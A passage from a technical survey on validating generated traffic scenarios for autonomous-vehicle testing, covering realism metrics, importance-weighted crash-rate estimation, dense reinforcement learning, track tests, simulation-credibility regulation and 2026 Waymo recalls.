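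They compared the generated traffic with real data on crash rate, crash type, crash severity and near misses, as well as speeds, distances and yielding. These comparisons are much more relevant to safety testing than a score dominated by uneventful driving. However, an engineer can adjust how many conflicts the critic accepts, so a realistic crash rate may only show that someone chose the right setting. The distribution of near misses is stronger evidence of realism, provided nobody tuned it to match the real data.

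The field mostly followed the leaderboard instead, but work on statistics for whole populations of vehicles has continued, for example in the counts of entering vehicles and abnormal events mentioned above. Liu and Yan, who co-wrote NeuralNDE, later helped build the test of competent driving that uses 11,701 recorded cut-ins.

Few simulators are compared with crash records because crashes are so rare that the comparison requires millions of simulated scenes. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles. In a scene where 20 vehicles travel at 13 m/s for 8 seconds, they cover about 1.3 miles in total, so roughly one scene in 190,000 should contain such a crash. Estimating the rate to within about 10% takes around 100 crashes, or 19 million scenes.

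The usual collision check is also far too crude for this. In the evaluation of OMEGA, 13.62% of recorded nuPlan scenes contained overlapping vehicles, about 26,000 times the expected share of crashes. Nearly all of these overlaps must be measurement errors or harmless contact between slightly oversized bounding boxes. If a simulator's vehicles overlap in 8% of scenes, we can't use crash records to tell whether it is better or worse than real traffic. Near misses are more practical to compare because they are common. In the same recordings, the ego vehicle had a time-to-collision below three seconds in 2.2% of frames.

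Crash records can also show which kinds of crash a generator covers, as in Zeng and colleagues' test against the NHTSA crash types. Such a test reveals missing types, but not whether the types occur in the right proportions.

### Asking people

People can spot a car that slides sideways or waits for no reason, even if no metric exists for it. In the BirdDreams study described earlier, 25 participants made 375 comparisons. They chose BirdDreams in 70% of the about 304 comparisons that weren't ties.

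The standard error would be 2.6 percentage points if all the decisions were independent, but they probably aren't, because each person made about 15 comparisons and may have been consistently strict about the same fault. In the worst case, the study has only 25 independent opinions and a standard error of about 9 points. The preference for BirdDreams would then be barely distinguishable from chance.

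Participants can judge whether a clip looks plausible, but not whether such events happen at a realistic rate. Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously once in 1,000 clips and simulated ones once in 100. Someone who watches 15 clips from the simulator has an 86% chance of seeing no dangerous cut-in. An unusual but real manoeuvre may also look fake. Showing participants a mixture of real and generated near misses would reveal how often they mistake one for the other. This would be a more relevant test for an adversary than comparing two simulators in ordinary traffic.

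Jiang and colleagues also used human judgement to assess SceneDiffuser's scenes, but they checked only whether each contained the requested manoeuvre, so a scene could pass without looking realistic.

### Why figures from different papers rarely compare

Zhou and colleagues examined ten earlier surveys of scenario generation, and all of them named validation as a major challenge, citing the lack of standard measures. The same system can get very different results under names that look identical:

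| Measurement | First result | Second result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge score of the 2023 winner | 0.517 | 0.645 | Code for detecting collisions and off-road driving |
| Challenge score of recorded driving | 0.722 | 0.833 | 2023 and 2025 versions of the score |
| minADE of Lu and colleagues' model | 1.11 m | 1.80 m | Data split and sampling method |
| Collision rate of Nexus on nuPlan | 43.1% | 27.2% | Evaluation by different teams |
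| CCFM's crash rate | 46.4% | 83.1% | nuScenes and nuPlan |

The first row shows *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which won with the lower score. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)*, the organisers replaced the collision and off-road calculations in December 2023. Comparing a 2023 paper with a 2026 one requires converting the scores first. *RLFTSim* does this by applying the 2025 weights to older results and assuming that the older models never differ from the recordings at red lights. This assumption probably makes their scores too high.

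The Nexus row matters more for this research's conclusions. In the OMEGA paper, correcting Nexus reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 43.1% to 17.4%. In Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' evaluation, the same correction also reduced the collision rate, but only from 27.2% to 23.9%. Both evaluations used nuPlan with two seconds of history and an eight-second future, but Pourkeshavarz and colleagues re-planned once per second and may have counted collisions differently.

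Longer simulations raise any rate that counts runs with at least one event. If 20% of runs contain a collision within 8 seconds and the risk stays constant, 43% will contain one within 20 seconds. Li and colleagues ran CCFM for both durations, so readers have to check which duration a reported rate refers to.

The results also depend on which planner drives the ego vehicle. AutoWorld had a collision rate of 8.1% when it controlled every vehicle. The ego vehicle collided with other agents in 10.5% of cases when a rule-based planner drove it, and in 13.1% with a learned planner. The share of time spent off the road more than doubled, from 5.9% to about 13%. The planners themselves may have caused part of these increases, but a simulator's score when it controls all the traffic is clearly an optimistic guide to how it will behave in a test.

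Even the re-planning rate can change the ranking. In 2023, the organisers' motion-prediction baseline scored 0.575 when it re-planned twice per second and 0.338 at ten times per second, because it had never learned to recover from its own errors. The original rules required ten updates per second, while the 2024 version of Waymo's *Sim Agents* allows one per second. Some models are too slow for either rate. Jiang and colleagues note that VBD's developers could re-plan every second on only 500 selected scenarios and tested the rest with trajectories fixed at the start.

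## What failures in generated scenes say about safety on the road

If a planner crashes in 30 of 100 generated scenarios, engineers can study the replays to find out what went wrong, but they can't conclude that it would crash in 30% of real traffic scenes. The generator produces dangerous situations far more often than they occur in real traffic.

### Finding faults and estimating risk

Engineers can act on a planner's failure without knowing how often the situation that caused it occurs. One realistic, avoidable crash is enough to show that the planner can fail and how. Pal and colleagues used their generator to find such failures by making one car cut in or brake suddenly near the ego vehicle. Their own planner beat another in ordinary traffic, but its performance dropped more than the other's under attack.

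A risk estimate is the number of crashes to expect per mile or per scene, so it depends on how often each situation occurs. A raw crash rate mostly reflects the choice of tests. In Zeng and colleagues' braking tests, for example, a tougher specification more than tripled the same planner's failure rate. A risk estimate also has to include unavoidable crashes, which researchers looking for faults often discard, because those crashes hurt people too.

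A developer who confuses the crash rate in generated scenes with the crash rate on the road may pick the worse planner. Suppose dangerous cut-ins occur in 1 of every 10,000 scenes on the road. Planner A crashes in 10% of them and in no other scenes, or 1 crash per 100,000 scenes. Planner B crashes in only 1% of them, but also in 1 of every 50,000 ordinary scenes, or about 2.1 crashes per 100,000 scenes in total. Planner B would look ten times safer on a test set of cut-ins but crash about twice as often on the road.

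### Weighting crashes by how often they would happen

*Importance weighting* corrects for the generator's preference for danger. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability under the generator. Each crash then counts as p(x)/q(x) crashes instead of one:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where n is the number of tests and I(x) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

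Suppose a cut-in has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000, and the generator produces it half the time. Its weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 100 tests end in 30 crashes, all in cut-ins, the estimate is

30 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.00006

or 6 crashes in 100,000 scenes. This agrees with a more direct calculation. About 50 of the tests contained a cut-in and 30 of those ended in a crash, so the planner crashes in about 60% of an event that happens once in 10,000 scenes.

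The estimate is much more reliable for cut-ins than for ordinary scenes. An ordinary scene has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or about 2, so if just one of the 30 crashes had happened in an ordinary scene, the estimate would have been about 2%, more than 300 times higher. Fifty ordinary tests without a crash can't rule out a crash rate of up to about 6% in such scenes. Showing that ordinary scenes add no more than another 6 crashes per 100,000 would take about 50,000 ordinary tests without a crash.

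The calculation also assumes that the generated cut-ins resemble real ones. If generated cut-ins mostly leave gaps of 8 m and real drivers mostly leave 20 m, the 60% figure is too high. Each exact manoeuvre then needs its own weight, because a single weight for all cut-ins doesn't correct the error.

Any error in the natural frequency changes the estimated crash rate in proportion. If the cut-in happens once in 5,000 scenes, the true rate is 12 crashes in 100,000 scenes, and if it happens once in 20,000, the rate is 3. More simulation doesn't help, because the frequency has to come from real traffic data. Suppose the engineers got their 1 in 10,000 from four cut-ins in 40,000 recorded scenes. With so few examples, the true frequency could plausibly be from about a quarter to two and a half times as high, which puts the crash rate between 1.6 and 15 in 100,000. Chance in the 50 simulated cut-ins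 adds much less uncertainty, roughly ±1.4 in 100,000.

Most of the hazard generators described so far can't use this correction as they stand. Guidance, projection and OMEGA's optimiser all change a sample without calculating the new sample's probability, so q(x) is unknown. SaFeR's traffic model gives each token a natural probability, but SaFeR always picks the token with the best score, so every other token has zero probability of being generated. Weighting can't correct for crashes that the generator never produces.

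### Dense reinforcement learning

The best-known attempt to estimate risk with learned adversaries is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), which kept both probabilities calculable by changing natural traffic as little as possible. Every tenth of a second, each surrounding car picks one of 33 actions: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. All cars follow natural probabilities, taken from recorded driving, except the one that currently poses the greatest danger. For that car, a network chooses the probability ε of a hostile manoeuvre, and the other actions share the remaining 1 − ε in their natural proportions.

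The weight of a whole test is the product of the ratios at each step:

W = Π p(action | situation) / q(action | situation)

The ratio is 1 at any step where every car behaves naturally, so a test with two hostile decisions has only a few ratios that differ from 1. If every variable had its own altered distribution, the product of the ratios could vary enormously from test to test. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) presents altering only a few critical variables as the way to handle rare events and high dimensions together.

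Feng and colleagues trained the network to make the estimate as precise as possible, which is different from causing as many crashes as possible. The reward is zero for a test without a crash, and for a crash it is

−W · W_b

where W_b is the weight under a second, fixed policy that collects the training data. Averaged over tests from that policy, W·W_b for crashes equals the average of W² over tests from the trained policy. That average is the only part of the estimate's variance that training can change. A crash with a large weight is therefore costly, because it means that the generator produces the crash too rarely and that a single occurrence will swing the estimate. An alternative version, which collected data with the policy it was training, caused more and more crashes but underestimated the crash rate.

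The word "dense" refers to the training data. At nearly every moment of driving, nothing a nearby car does in the next second could cause a crash, and these moments make it hard to learn from the few that matter. Feng and colleagues removed them and joined the remaining critical moments together. For 400 m runs on a two-lane motorway, this discarded 99.8% of the time steps. When they trained adversaries simply to cause crashes, ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, but the dense version did.

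They then counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained adversaries | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
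| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

On the two-lane motorway, the raw crash rate was 3.2 in 1,000 tests, compared with 1.6 in 10 million in natural traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common, but the number of tests needed fell only 2,100-fold because a few heavily weighted crashes dominated the average. If every crash had counted equally, about 30 would have given the required precision, and producing them would have taken 9,400 tests, a tenth of the number actually needed.

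After weighting, the rates of each crash type and the distributions of impact speed and near misses matched those in natural traffic, within the precision of the test. That precision was low for crashes, because the 234 million natural tests Feng and colleagues ran for comparison would contain only about 37 crashes across all types at the measured rate.

The estimate is described as unbiased, meaning that it has the same expected value as in the simulated natural traffic. Whether it matches real roads depends on how realistic that traffic is, and NeuralNDE's comparison with crash records only partly shows that it is realistic. Small errors in the traffic model can also multiply. If the model makes each of ten consecutive hostile actions 10% too likely, the weight of the resulting crash is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times too large.

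Later work adapts the testing environment to the vehicle under test. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) still defines the crash rate as an average over natural traffic, so the result depends on how often each situation occurs in that traffic.

### Running the same scenario on a track

For the track tests, Feng and colleagues used the open-source driving software Autoware to drive a real Lincoln MKZ. The other cars existed only in a simulator, which tracked the Lincoln's position and moved them in response. The tests therefore included the real car's steering, brakes and delays without risking a real collision.

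The track results are weaker evidence that the simulation predicts real crashes. Nobody could drive 25 or 21 million natural tests, so those figures must be calculated, and nothing independent confirms the crash rates measured on the tracks. A rare crash with a large weight may not have occurred in 156 tests, in which case the estimate and its stated uncertainty would both be too low. Feng and colleagues trained the adversaries in digital copies of the two tracks, but a crash rate from each track does not show whether individual tests matched the simulation.

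Testers can check simulation results directly by repeating individual scenarios in physical tests and comparing the outcomes. IAMTS's *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains* (2021) describes a four-step procedure for validating simulations against physical tests, but it doesn't show how well any particular traffic generator would perform.

Small differences between simulation and the road can reverse the outcome of a test. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 13 m/s towards a stationary car. In simulation, it brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 2 m short. If the real ego vehicle starts to brake 0.3 seconds later, it travels another 3.9 m first and hits the stationary car at about 5.5 m/s, or 20 km/h. The simulated and real speeds may agree closely for most of the run, so a comparison of average speeds could miss the delay that causes the collision.

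Repeating simulated crashes on a test track reveals only false failures, where the planner crashes in simulation but not in reality. If 12 of 20 simulated crashes happen again on the track, simulator errors may have caused the other eight. To find false passes, where the planner does well in simulation but would crash in reality, engineers also have to repeat runs in which it did well. If 1% of those runs would really end in a crash, 20 randomly chosen repeats have only an 18% chance of including one. Repeating the runs that came closest to a crash should work better, because a small difference between the simulator and the track could turn them into crashes.

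### What a planner-only test leaves out

In a planner-only test, the planner receives the other vehicles' positions, headings and speeds as facts. Pal and colleagues, for example, give their planners a detailed map and the recent movements of the other road users. This makes a failure easy to attribute, because the planner had data on the car it hit. But a real vehicle first has to detect that car in camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses), and may do so late, in the wrong place or not at all.

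A planner-only test can miss more crashes than it finds. In the earlier example, the planner crashed in 6 of 100,000 scenes. Suppose the cameras also fail to detect a stopped vehicle in low sun, and this causes a crash once in 10,000 scenes. That adds 10 crashes per 100,000 scenes, none of which would appear in a test of the planner alone.

Feng and colleagues' track tests don't close this gap, because laser pulses don't bounce off virtual cars. Their method also covers only part of the driving environment. Their tests mainly vary the road geometry and the moving objects, which are two of the six layers in a model they cite. The other four are road furniture and rules, temporary changes, environmental conditions and digital information.

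Simulated sensors can extend the test to the complete software, but then the sensor models need checking too. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) recommends documenting a sensor model's credibility within the simulator that uses it, and calls for similar documentation for every other part of the system.

### What regulators require of simulation evidence

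The EU's main rules for fully automated vehicles, which date from 2022 and are available on EUR-Lex, let manufacturers use simulation to get a type of vehicle approved, but the approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where relevant to the vehicle's intended use. The cut-in tests must include both avoidable and unavoidable collisions, and the road tests include roadworks marked by signs and cones.

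A separate part of the rules covers the credibility of the simulation. Among other things, the manufacturer has to:

- compare simulation with reality on suitable measures, such as detection rate, time-to-collision or the moment when braking starts, and justify the tolerance it allows;
- test the simulation over a wide enough range of inputs to find where it becomes unstable or unrealistic;
- identify the inputs that affect the results most;
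- estimate the uncertainty of the results and add safety margins where necessary;
- report the variance of any random model and be able to repeat its runs exactly.

The last point applies directly to diffusion models, though storing the random seed and the software version should largely solve it. The rules' "environment model" also covers traffic generators, because it includes how road users interact. Manufacturers can validate the environment model separately or as part of the whole system.

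The rules set no numerical threshold for how closely a simulation must match reality. The manufacturer proposes one and the authority assesses it. The credibility part also has no requirement on how often each scenario occurs in traffic. A simulator could therefore meet every credibility requirement even if its raw crash rate were useless as an estimate of risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, lifting the limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year for automated valet parking but leaving the credibility rules unchanged.

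An annex to UN Regulation No. 171, also published by EUR-Lex, already includes a credibility assessment for virtual testing of driver assistance. One of the two instruments the UN has prepared for self-driving vehicles is a global technical regulation, which countries can adopt into their own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the regulation requires a safety case supported by virtual, track and real-world tests, followed by monitoring once the vehicles are in use. A June 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The simulation company rFpro writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft also requires them to explain discrepancies between simulated and real results.

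The other instrument is a UN Regulation for approving automated driving systems, provisionally No. 185. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. The guidance on interpreting the new rules is unfinished, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a vote on that guidance for March.

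### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 involved hazards that generators of vehicle-to-vehicle conflicts don't represent. The first began on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and restricted where and when its cars could drive in such conditions. It was still developing a permanent remedy in early May.

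The second recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the problem to cars failing to recognise the zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. By 29 June, Waymo had updated all its driverless cars.

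The problem apparently persisted. In November, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, and days later the company filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, which relies on press reports, says three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy.

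Many of the generators covered here would record no failure for these cars. Their maps mark a closed freeway lane as drivable, so a car that passes between the cones has a road violation of zero. If the lane is empty, the car also has no overlap and an infinite time-to-collision. Flood water is not represented at all, and the usual motion models assume that the tyres keep their grip. Importance weighting cannot correct for these gaps, because a scenario that neither the traffic model nor the generator can produce adds nothing to the estimated risk.

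Engineers could add some of this fairly easily. Removing the closed lane from the drivable area would at least make the violation visible. But if the simulator also told the planner that the lane was closed, it would not test whether the car could recognise the signs and cones, which was part of Waymo's problem. The flood is better suited to planner-only testing, because the car had already detected the water and then responded wrongly.

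The filings show that serious faults can occur without another vehicle doing anything dangerous, and a search for better adversaries would not find such faults. The filings don't describe how Waymo had tested its software, so they are not evidence that its simulations lacked construction zones or floods.
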